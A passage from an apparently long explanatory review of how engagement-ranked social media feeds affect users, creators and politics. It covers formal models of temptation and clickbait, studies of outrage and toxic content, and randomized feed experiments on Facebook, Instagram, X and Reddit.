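| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Visits nearly double in length but lose nine-tenths of their value to the user. The platform's charts would show steady success until the user quit "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only *p*, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the visit worth exactly nothing to the user.

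Longer visits can also mean that users are getting more value. If the platform instead leaves *p* at 0 and raises *q* to about 0.947 by showing content that stays interesting for longer, visits again last 19 items, but each visit is worth 19 rather than 1. Visit length alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Most real changes probably combine the two, since compelling videos are often more enjoyable as well. Suppose each item's value rises with its pull, so that *v* is 2 + *p*. The worth of a visit then peaks at nearly 15, when *p* is about 0.68 and the visit lasts about 12 items. Engagement is a good guide up to that point, but a platform that maximizes it would extend visits to about 30 items, where their worth is back to zero.

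The platform in this model is meant to make its users happy, and it fails only because its design assumes that people do what they want to do. The model therefore supports Russell's view that a bad proxy can cause trouble without bad intentions. It doesn't support his claim about preferences, because the user's tastes never change. It also can't explain a feed that leaves people worse off on average than having no feed, because the user's reflective self correctly predicts the value of a visit and stays away when it is negative. For a feed to do that, people would have to misjudge their own future behavior, and testing whether they do requires experiments on self-control and time use.

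### When users can steer the feed

A user who understands this could try to train the algorithm by refusing tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when doing so is worthwhile. In this model, the user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm maximizes engagement over a session and infers what kind of user it has from the items the user accepts and refuses.

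One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose the singer's songs keep her listening for 30 minutes and calm music for 10. If she accepts whatever comes on, the singer produces three times as much engagement, so the algorithm plays only the singer. Calm music produces more engagement only if she accepts the singer less than a third of the time.

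Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for a benefit that comes later. Shirali proves that users can steer the algorithm toward what they really want if they plan further ahead than a critical horizon. Otherwise, they keep getting the tempting items. The horizon can be long, partly because other users really do prefer the singer and the algorithm has to tell the two groups apart. These results are for an idealized algorithm that knows how each type of user behaves and responds perfectly, so we can't infer from them how long the horizon would be on TikTok.

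The horizon shortens considerably if users can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that only shows they aren't interested. Many platforms have a button like this, but Milli and colleagues note that studies have found users with such controls often still struggle to make their recommendations match what they say they want. And if Epstein and colleagues are right about replies, people who argue with posts they hate are doing the opposite of what a far-sighted user would do.

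### Are stated preferences any more reliable?

The case against engagement so far assumes that what people say is a better guide to what they value than what they do. Economists have usually trusted behavior more. Stated preferences may not predict behavior, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, and people may give the answer they think a researcher wants to hear. Stating a preference also takes little effort, whereas watching something for an hour means giving up that hour. Someone who asks for even-handed reporting and then reads gossip may prefer the gossip.

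The audit of Twitter offers some evidence that people are sincere about what they value. Participants who wanted to impress the researchers would presumably have asked for civil tweets from their opponents, but they actually asked for fewer tweets from opponents and kept the tweets attacking them. In the study of X, people's stated values also matched the accounts they followed and the posts they liked and reposted, which shouldn't happen if those values were pure invention. Following and reposting are fairly public, though, so people may do them partly for show. The conflict in that study was as much between reposting and replying as between what people said and what they did.

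People may also answer sincerely but describe an idealized self, whose reading list they wouldn't enjoy. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment comparing an algorithm built to recommend what people actually wanted with one built to recommend what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first algorithm's recommendations and enjoyed them more. But with the second algorithm, they felt better off, felt their time was better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

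That is decent evidence that people sincerely hold the ideals they state. It won't fully persuade a skeptic, because feeling better off is also self-reported. The extra enjoyment has some value too, and it isn't obvious that how people judge an evening afterward should always matter more than how much they enjoyed it at the time.

Evidence from behavior is harder for the skeptic to dismiss. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can improve user retention. If they are right, asking people what they want helps predict whether they will come back, which is itself a behavior. The workshop's consensus is not published data, but the companies have good reason to care about retention and plenty of opportunity to measure it.

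Critics of engagement usually propose giving stated preferences more weight, rather than discarding engagement entirely. This is difficult because people answer surveys far less often than they click, and it carries the risk that appeared in the third Twitter feed. Epstein told 404 Media that designers of value-based feeds must be "very aware" that they could create value echo chambers, though he guessed that many people care about seeing diverse content.

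A single question about each post may be too crude to reveal what people value. The participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* wanted both trustworthiness and relevance, and kept trading one against the other as they described their ideal feed. If people work out what they want only when they see what they would have to give up, a platform can't simply read their preferences from surveys or clicks.

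## How does engagement feedback teach people to post outrage?

Ranking software uses likes to choose what to show next, and authors use them to judge how a post was received. If someone's angry complaint about a politician gets forty likes instead of the usual five, they may well write another. Followers who see both posts may conclude that this is how people on the platform talk about politics, and join in. A feed could fill with outrage this way even if nobody's taste in reading had changed.

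The ranking model, ordinary users and professional creators all learn from this feedback in different ways. The ranking model learns what to show, and on X it may have learned from angry replies to show people more posts they dislike. Ordinary users respond to likes and to what they see others doing, mostly without a plan. Professional creators, including YouTubers, news outlets and politicians, watch their numbers and can deliberately change what they post, because attention brings them money or votes. Only the ranking model has a fixed objective in Russell's sense. A company could also replace the model overnight, but it couldn't change people's habits that quickly.

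### Likes and the next day's outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 ordinary users. They counted a tweet as moral outrage if its author reacted to a perceived moral violation with feelings such as anger, disgust or contempt, and wanted to blame or punish someone. They trained software on 26,000 tweets from five public controversies to recognize outrage, and its labels matched those of expert readers about as well as the experts' labels matched each other.

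Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court, so they were probably interested in politics. The other half had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from an overbooked plane. The researchers tested whether the likes and shares that a person's outrage earned on one day predicted how much outrage that person posted the next day. They adjusted for each person's number of followers, how often the person tweeted, the person's outrage over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets.

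More feedback predicted more outrage in both groups, but the effect was small. If a user who averages 5 likes and shares per tweet gets 10 for an outraged one, the model predicts 2–3% more outrage the next day. For someone who posts ten outraged tweets a week, a lasting increase of that size would mean about one extra outraged tweet a month.

Brady and colleagues argue that small effects can add up over time and across a network, and that feedback to politicians can jump by far more than 100%. But a steady ten likes a day would keep raising a person's outrage by 2–3% a day only if each day's extra outrage became a habit. People may do most of their adjusting early, since users who had been tweeting longest responded least to recent feedback. These users may have learned years ago that outrage gets positive feedback, in which case the 2–3% understates the total effect. Or people who stay on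 Twitter for years may care less about likes.

The researchers describe this as reinforcement learning, the same idea behind the long-horizon recommenders, but applied to people. In that theory, a reward affects learning to the extent that it is larger or smaller than expected, so they compared each day's feedback with the average for the previous week. When outrage got more feedback than usual, people in both groups posted more of it the next day. When it got less than usual, the politically engaged group posted less of it, but the other group showed no reliable change. The theory predicts both responses, so the results only partly support it.

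The weakness of the Twitter data is that a two-day scandal could raise both Monday's likes and Tuesday's outrage. The results held when the researchers allowed for events on particular days, but this adjustment works best for events that affect everyone and could miss a quarrel among a small group of users. Two experiments with 240 people in a simulated version of Twitter also support the conclusion that positive feedback for outrage makes people more likely to express it again. They are better evidence of causation because no real scandal could be driving both the feedback and the posts, but a simulation is less useful for learning how strongly people respond to likes from their actual friends.

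People also seem to copy those around them. Users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, and they were less sensitive to likes. That makes sense if people use likes mainly to learn what others approve of, because someone surrounded by outrage already knows. The British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* describes people with moderate networks as particularly sensitive to likes and shares. Feedback may therefore spread outrage most where it isn't yet normal.

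The society's article also quotes Molly Crockett, the senior author, who calls the amplification of outrage "a clear consequence of social media's business model". The study's data don't establish that. The likes came from people, who would also give them on a chronological feed with a like button, and some simulated networks turn hostile without any ranking. Engagement ranking may increase the effect by showing outraged posts to more people, but the researchers didn't vary the ranking, so they couldn't measure how much it adds.

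The study also does not show that people's preferences shifted. A person who posts more outrage after getting likes for it may want the same things as before, including likes, and have learned a better way to get likes.

### Mistaking how angry other people are

If people copy a norm, it matters whether they perceive it correctly. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a later survey in which Twitter users reported, shortly after tweeting, how outraged they had felt. Other people then read the tweets and judged how outraged the writers had been. The readers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported, and the error was larger among readers who spent more time on social media learning about politics.

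The people who wrote the tweets might be playing down their anger, since someone who has just called a senator a disgrace may prefer to seem calm. The follow-up experiments depend less on who is right about any one tweet. In those experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the outrage of the whole group, and to believe that its members were more extreme, more hostile to the other side and more accepting of hostile language than they were.

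Together, the two studies suggest how the loop could continue without anyone becoming angrier. A user exaggerates a little for likes, readers take the exaggeration at face value, and some of them match the tone they think is normal there. But the researchers tested these steps separately, and neither study tracked how far one exaggerated post's influence spread through a network.

### Posts about the other side

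Politicians and news outlets have much more to gain from feedback than ordinary users do. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analyzed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets from American news outlets and members of Congress to find out what earns feedback. They counted words referring to the poster's political opponents (the out-group), words referring to the poster's own side, and several kinds of emotional language. They then estimated how each additional word of each kind changed the number of shares, adjusting for factors such as the account's follower count.

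| One more word of this kind | Change in shares and retweets |
|---|---|
| About political opponents | +67% |
| About the author's own side | no significant change |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral emotion | +10% |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

Naming opponents had more than twice as large an effect for politicians (99%) as for news outlets (41%), and the effect was similar across both platforms and both parties. On Facebook, each word about opponents also roughly doubled the number of "angry" reactions.

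Although the title refers to animosity, the study counts mentions of the out-group whether or not they are hostile. One of the most shared Facebook posts from liberal outlets just announces that President Trump has been impeached. "Trump" is an out-group word for a liberal outlet, so the post counts toward the effect even though it contains no insult and reports news people would have shared anyway. The researchers checked whether famous names explained the result, and found that words such as "leftist" and "right-wing" had an even larger effect, of 91%, which no single politician can account for. The angry reactions also suggest that many of these posts appealed to hostility. Still, the data are correlational, and Rathje and colleagues say it is unclear how much the platforms' algorithms contributed.

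The posts also come from a bitter period of American politics before the 2020 election. A follow-up, *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, used data from July 2024, when a gunman tried to assassinate Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. Hostility to the other side was ordinarily still the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own side became much more important right after these events. So the reward for hostility has lasted for years, but it varies with the news, and a creator who follows engagement closely would sometimes learn to express solidarity instead.

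### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favor "meaningful social interactions". The company wanted people to talk with friends and family rather than passively watch videos, so it gave more weight to comments and reactions. According to leaked documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, a like counted for one point, an emoji reaction for five and a substantial comment for thirty. On that scale, a post with 100 likes scores 100, while a post with 20 likes and ten substantial, angry comments scores 320.

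The Journal reported that Facebook's own researchers then found publishers and political parties shifting their posts toward outrage and sensationalism. Parties in Europe had complained to the company about it. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and said it had changed them because of the algorithm. This fits the American data, where words about opponents were especially good at attracting comments and angry reactions. Rathje and colleagues conclude that the algorithm change may have helped promote hostile posts, though they did not compare posts from before and after it.

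The parties' complaints are informative because the parties were describing their own decisions, though a party that has turned negative has an obvious reason to blame Facebook, and election campaigns may also have changed what parties posted. To turn negative, a party only needed to see which posts reached people. It didn't have to become angrier or think that voters wanted more attacks.

Facebook later cut the weight on reshares, and in September 2020 it reduced the weight on the "angry" reaction to zero. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that, according to company data scientists, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. So at least one correction seems to have done the company no harm by its own measure, but it came more than two years after the announcement, when parties and publishers had already had plenty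 of practice at posting outrage.

### Hiding toxic posts

A more direct way to test whether people copy hostility is to hide hostile posts and see what they write. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, Stalinski reports an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen participants for six weeks.

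Those participants spent less time on the three platforms, looked at less content and saw fewer ads, which is evidence that a company could lose money by removing toxic content. They also spent more time on platforms that the extension didn't cover, so some of the lost business went to competitors. A platform that removed toxic content on its own might lose more than if all its rivals did the same. A separate survey experiment suggests that toxic content holds people's attention partly by making them curious.

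The participants' own posts also became less toxic. They may have been copying a politer norm, or they may have seen fewer insults to respond to. The second explanation requires no learning, and if it is right, their old habits would probably return as soon as the extension was switched off. The experiment also didn't test whether likes teach people to be rude, because it changed what people saw but not how many likes they got for rude posts.

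A much larger experiment shows why it helps to separate these explanations. On an Indian video-sharing platform, some users received random posts instead of the usual ranked ones. They shared fewer toxic posts, but *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) attributes more of the decline to users viewing fewer posts overall than to their being less likely to share the toxic posts they saw.

The neighborhood network Nextdoor found even less sign of copying. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users in all. One trial hid comments that users had reported. The other, in 2023 and 2024, used software to score posts and comments as soon as people wrote them and kept the offensive ones out of the newsfeed. The filters made offensive content less visible, but they did not change how much people joined in, how many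 offensive posts they wrote or how often they visited.

These results conflict with Stalinski's on both engagement and imitation. Differences between the platforms may explain part of the conflict. Nextdoor users mostly talk to people who live nearby, and there may be less toxic content to remove than in political arguments on Twitter. If a filter hides one post in a hundred, even a strong tendency to copy toxic posts would be hard to detect. The browser extension also worked on three platforms at once, so it probably changed more of what each person saw in a day. Until someone runs the same filter on both kinds of platform, the safest reading is that exposure to toxic posts can make people's own posts more toxic, but doesn't do so everywhere.

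### A model of clickbait and quality

Formal models can show what professional creators would do if they responded perfectly to a platform's incentives. In the model by Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, creators compete to have the platform recommend their posts. Each one chooses how much quality (*q*) to put into a post, for instance by checking facts, and how much gaming (*g*), such as sensational language. Both raise engagement, but readers like quality and dislike gaming. In one version of the model,

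engagement = *q* + *g*,

value to the reader = *q* − *g*/*t* + *α*,

cost to the creator = *q* + *γg*.

Here *t* is the reader's tolerance for gaming, *α* is the value of a post that took no effort, and *γ* is the cost of gaming relative to quality. The reader ignores any post whose value is below zero. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows their post to the reader, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose there are two creators, *t* and *α* are both 1, and gaming takes no effort (*γ* = 0). Under engagement ranking, each creator adds as much sensationalism as the reader will tolerate, which is *q* + 1. After that, a creator can beat the other only by raising quality, because readers tolerate more sensationalism in better posts. If one creator's quality were predictable, the other could win by doing slightly better, so at equilibrium each picks a quality level at random between 0 and 1. The better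 post wins, and its quality averages two-thirds.

The table compares this with random recommendations and with an ideal platform that can rank by quality directly. The figures are averages for the post the reader sees.

| Ranking rule | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

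Engagement ranking gives readers better-made posts than random recommendations do, but leaves them worse off because the gaming cancels all the benefit. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this result always holds in this version of the model when readers are alike and would get some value from a post that took no effort. When readers differ in how much gaming they tolerate, engagement ranking can be better or worse for them than random recommendations. It can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators aim at separate groups of readers and put less effort into quality.

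They also find that when gaming takes more effort, the quality of what people read falls, because creators put effort into gaming that would otherwise have gone into quality. In the example, if gaming takes half as much effort as quality (*γ* = 0.5), average quality falls from 0.67 to 0.14. They suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them. But the reader in this example is slightly better off when gaming takes more effort, with an average value of about 0.08 instead of 0, because some posts now contain less sensationalism than the reader would tolerate. Publishing the formula would therefore improve quality here without making the reader better off.

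The model predicts that better posts will also be more sensational. To test this, the researchers used survey data from Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, measuring gaming by the author's anger and quality by the number of likes. They found a weak positive correlation (0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed). This correlation isn't strong evidence for the prediction, because likes are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes directly, the correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better than the rest.

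As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two selves, the harm in this model requires no change in anyone's tastes, but here it comes from creators adapting to the measure that the platform maximizes. This model assumes that readers know what a post is worth to them and ignore it when the value is negative, but people sometimes click on a headline and regret it.

### Does ranking change what everyone can read?

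Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have focused too much on whether ranked feeds change readers' beliefs. Ranking also rewards some messages over others, which teaches people who post on the platform what will spread and gradually changes what is available to read. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment". On this view, an experiment could find that a feed has no effect on its readers' opinions even though ranking has made the whole platform more hostile or less accurate.

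He applies this to two experiments that seem to disagree. One changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 US election and had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. A later one on X did shift some opinions. Both results are compatible with a large change in supply, because neither experiment was designed to detect one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of posts were hostile before engagement ranking, and that years of feedback have raised this to 20%. The ranked feed favors hostile posts, so 30% of what it shows is hostile, while a chronological feed shows the 20% that people now write. Researchers who move a random group to the chronological feed will see its exposure to hostile posts fall by ten percentage points. If engagement ranking had never been introduced, those people would have seen only 10% hostile posts, so the experiment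 measures only half of the full twenty-point effect.

Running the experiment longer wouldn't solve this. Creators respond to their whole audience, so they have no reason to change their posts when a few thousand people out of hundreds of millions switch to another feed. Researchers would need to change the ranking for whole communities or countries and track what people there post. Facebook's 2018 change affected enough people to alter creators' incentives, but the company applied it to everyone, which left no comparison group.

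Individual experiments can still test parts of the argument. The simulated Twitter experiments tested whether feedback changes what people post, and the trials that hid content tested whether people copy what they see. If no study had found either effect, we would have reason to doubt that the argument applies to ordinary users. Feedback does have a small effect on what people post, but the evidence on copying is mixed.

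Professional creators may matter more, since they write much of what people read and have stronger reasons to respond to engagement metrics. Munger, a political scientist, thinks audience feedback on producers is "by far the largest effect" of social media, but he bases this on his own supply-and-demand model, not a measurement of the effect.

The most direct test of the supply argument on professionals counts against it. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, analyzed more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates for the US Congress in 2020 and 2022. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and Trump's impeachment got much more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care, which voters said they cared about more. Yet candidates mostly tweeted about what voters cared about. Even those who got an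 especially large engagement boost from divisive subjects were no more likely to tweet about them.

Part of the explanation is that the boost shrinks as a candidate returns to the same divisive subject, so the first tweet about impeachment does better than the twentieth. Ramaswamy and Bailey also suggest that candidates stay close to voters' priorities because they have to answer to them. Neither reason rules out a change in tone, which the study didn't measure. A candidate can tweet about health care every day and attack the other party in every tweet. The restraint that Ramaswamy and Bailey found among candidates also may not extend to people whose income depends on views, such as YouTubers who live on advertising, because they have no voters to answer to.

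## Do engagement-ranked feeds change political views or deepen polarization?

Russell's claim that feeds push people toward political extremes is mainly about the people who read feeds, not those who post in them. Researchers can use randomized experiments to test effects on readers more easily than effects on what people post.

Surveys in these studies usually cover both opinions on issues, such as how much immigration matters, and affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. The two can change separately. For example, someone may come to detest Democrats without changing their mind about any policy.

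### Meta's experiments in the 2020 election

Around the 2020 US election, researchers from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and outside academics ran experiments on consenting users. Meta didn't pay the academics and couldn't block any results, and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis. Three of the experiments changed users' feeds from September 24 to December 23.

The most direct test of engagement ranking replaced it with a chronological feed. The test covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both. On Facebook,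 they saw less uncivil content, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The chronological feed didn't significantly change their affective polarization, their polarization on issues or their political knowledge.

A second experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook's feed. This lowered people's knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations but had no significant effect on their polarization, according to an economist's comparison of all three experiments (Cunningham, 2023).

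The third study tested whether hearing mostly from their own side makes people more extreme. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median American user got about 50% of what they saw on Facebook from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and about 15% from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political content made up about 7% of the median user's feed.

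In an experiment with 23,377 users, Nyhan and colleagues moved like-minded sources down the feed. These sources supplied 36% of what the treated group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. Most of the replacement content came from sources without a clear leaning rather than from opponents. The treated group also saw less uncivil language and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. However, the two groups didn't differ measurably on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

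Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each of those measures. For affective polarization, Cunningham puts the margin of error at about 0.03 SD in all three experiments, so a smaller change could have gone undetected.

Critics of the platforms use the same data to argue, correctly, that ranking affects how much divisive content people see. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* points out that Facebook's normal feed contained more uncivil language and less content from the other side than the feed with fewer like-minded sources. But seeing more divisive content is harmful only if it changes the people who see it, and the surveys found no such change.

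### A control group whose feed changed

While the experiments were running, Meta also made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking. These "break-glass" measures were meant to slow viral content and tighten the moderation of inflammatory posts (Tech Policy Press, *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*). Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report 63 such measures in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* and argue that the changes undermine the chronological-feed experiment. The control group kept Facebook's ordinary feed, so for part of the study it had an unusually restrained version of the algorithm.

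Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the emergency changes. If that drop applied in full to the experiment, the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content would have been only about 22% lower in normal times. (With the chronological feed's share set at 100, the ranked feed's was 59.1, and 59.1/0.76 is about 78.) This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods don't fully overlap.

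*Science*, which had published the experiment, added an editorial because its editors wanted a more prominent caveat, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that the more serious problem is a control condition that changed partway through. The dispute then widened to industry's role in such research. Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, two members of the Meta project, took one side. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* takes the other, and objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

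The criticism most weakens the finding that Facebook's algorithm protects people from untrustworthy content. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, but makes it harder to generalize, because a ranked feed without the emergency measures might differ more from a chronological one. In the other two experiments, the treatment groups also had ranked feeds, so the measures probably affected both treatment and control groups, though they may have left less hostile content for the treatments to remove. The measures are unlikely to explain the null results entirely, because a later experiment on X also found that turning off the algorithm left people's politics unchanged.

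### Turning X's algorithm on

The Meta experiments took ranking away from people who were already used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people start using it. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between its ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the study could test both turning the algorithm off and turning it on.

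| Effect in SDs | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
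| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 25% of those who moved to the ranked feed said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. That is a large difference for seven weeks. But the estimate is based on about 1,200 people, and the combined effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations. The effect can't keep growing at that rate, because it would reach nearly a full standard deviation within a year, so most of it probably comes early.

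Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. The ranked feed also showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents and barely changed among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

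Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect. People who moved to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left. Long-time users of the ranked feed had presumably followed such accounts years before, so they kept seeing their posts after switching the algorithm off. The same could have happened in the Meta experiments. It might also explain why some experiments in which people quit Facebook altogether found political effects.

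The explanation is plausible, but nobody in the study moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one and back, so the persistence is inferred from the lists of accounts people followed. The two groups also differed from the start, because people had to actively choose the chronological feed. Those who did were somewhat older and better educated and used X more often. Adjusting for such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it.

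The experiment is good evidence that a deployed feed can change political opinions, but it doesn't show that maximizing engagement was the reason. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the shift was a by-product of ranking for attention when the most engaging political content happened to be conservative. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, by then Elon Musk. They cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content years before he bought the company, which suggests that his preferences aren't the whole explanation. Because the experiment switched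 the entire algorithm on or off, it can't separate the effect of ranking for engagement from the effect of the owner's preferences.

A shift in opinion also does not amount to the preference shift that Russell describes. Someone who follows a conservative activist after seeing the activist's posts may have acquired a new taste, or may have found an account they would always have liked. Russell's mechanism further requires the change to make people easier to engage. Engagement did rise in the experiment, but the ranked feed may simply have been more entertaining.

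### Re-ranking hostile posts

None of the experiments so far changed affective polarization. A chronological feed may be a poor test of this effect because it removes some divisive content but adds other political content. Researchers can make a more precise change by moving only hostile posts.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change the position of posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that after ten days with fewer such posts near the top, the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties had narrowed by 2.1 degrees on the 100-degree feeling thermometer. Ten days is too short to learn whether such a change would last.

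The method matters because researchers can use it without the platform's permission. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research center, describes a *Science* commentary on the experiment and notes that real-world tests of platform features generally require the platform's collaboration, which companies rarely give. With an extension, researchers can also test feeds that no company offers.

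Stray and colleagues used the same approach in a larger and longer experiment, which they led from CHAI, Russell's center. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension altered the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for people using desktop computers. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

- One moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
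- One did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- One replaced some political posts with posts that challenge stereotypes, for example by showing a liberal who holds a typically conservative view.
- One replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

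On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap, one component of that index, narrowed by 1.5 degrees, as people became a little warmer toward the other side and a little cooler toward their own. Their trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but the researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

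The feed that also moved outrage down (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD) performed best, but neither did much better than the others. The difference between the feed that also moved outrage down and the one that only moved constructive posts up was not statistically significant.

The alternative feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. The increase suggests that X's own ranking hadn't maximized time spent, since feeds designed for another purpose did better. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes, so a feed can apparently make people a little less hostile while making their time online less pleasant.

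The main finding, on affective polarization, needs some caution because it was one of ten outcomes the researchers had committed to testing, and the effect only just passed the usual test of significance. All five alternatives had effects in the same direction, which is encouraging, but they shared a control group. If that group happened to be unusually hostile, all five would look good. Many participants also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and the final survey received 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that the dropouts differed between the groups.

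In an earlier experiment, Levy (2021) asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side. Stray and colleagues report that this narrowed the thermometer gap by 0.96 degrees. So three experiments with different methods have found small effects in the same direction.

### Why the results are less contradictory than they look

| Change to the feed | Platform | Length | Change in affective polarization |
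|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | Facebook, Instagram | 3 months | Under 0.03 SD, not significant |
| No reshared posts | Facebook | 3 months | Under 0.03 SD, not significant |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Facebook | 3 months | Under 0.03 SD, not significant |
| Ranking switched on or off | X | 7 weeks | Close to zero, not significant |
| Hostile posts moved down | X | 10 days | −2.1 degrees |
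| Average of five alternative rankings | Facebook, Reddit, X | 6 months | −1.5 degrees (−0.027 SD on the index) |

The results of these experiments may be consistent, even though only some found a significant effect. The 0.027 SD effect in the last one is smaller than the Meta experiments' margin of error, so an effect of that size could have been present on Facebook in 2020 without reaching significance.

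Effects of this size call for very large samples. An anonymous referee made this point about a plan to assign 1,600 people to different feeds on the platform Bluesky, in the published reviews of Brady (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. The plan could detect effects of 0.10 SD, but the referee said that those in the field were usually much smaller. Levy's, which the referee considered one of the larger ones, was 0.03 to 0.06 SD in a sample of 17,635. (Exposure can also be very brief, as in the YouTube experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, where people watched up to five videos in one session.)

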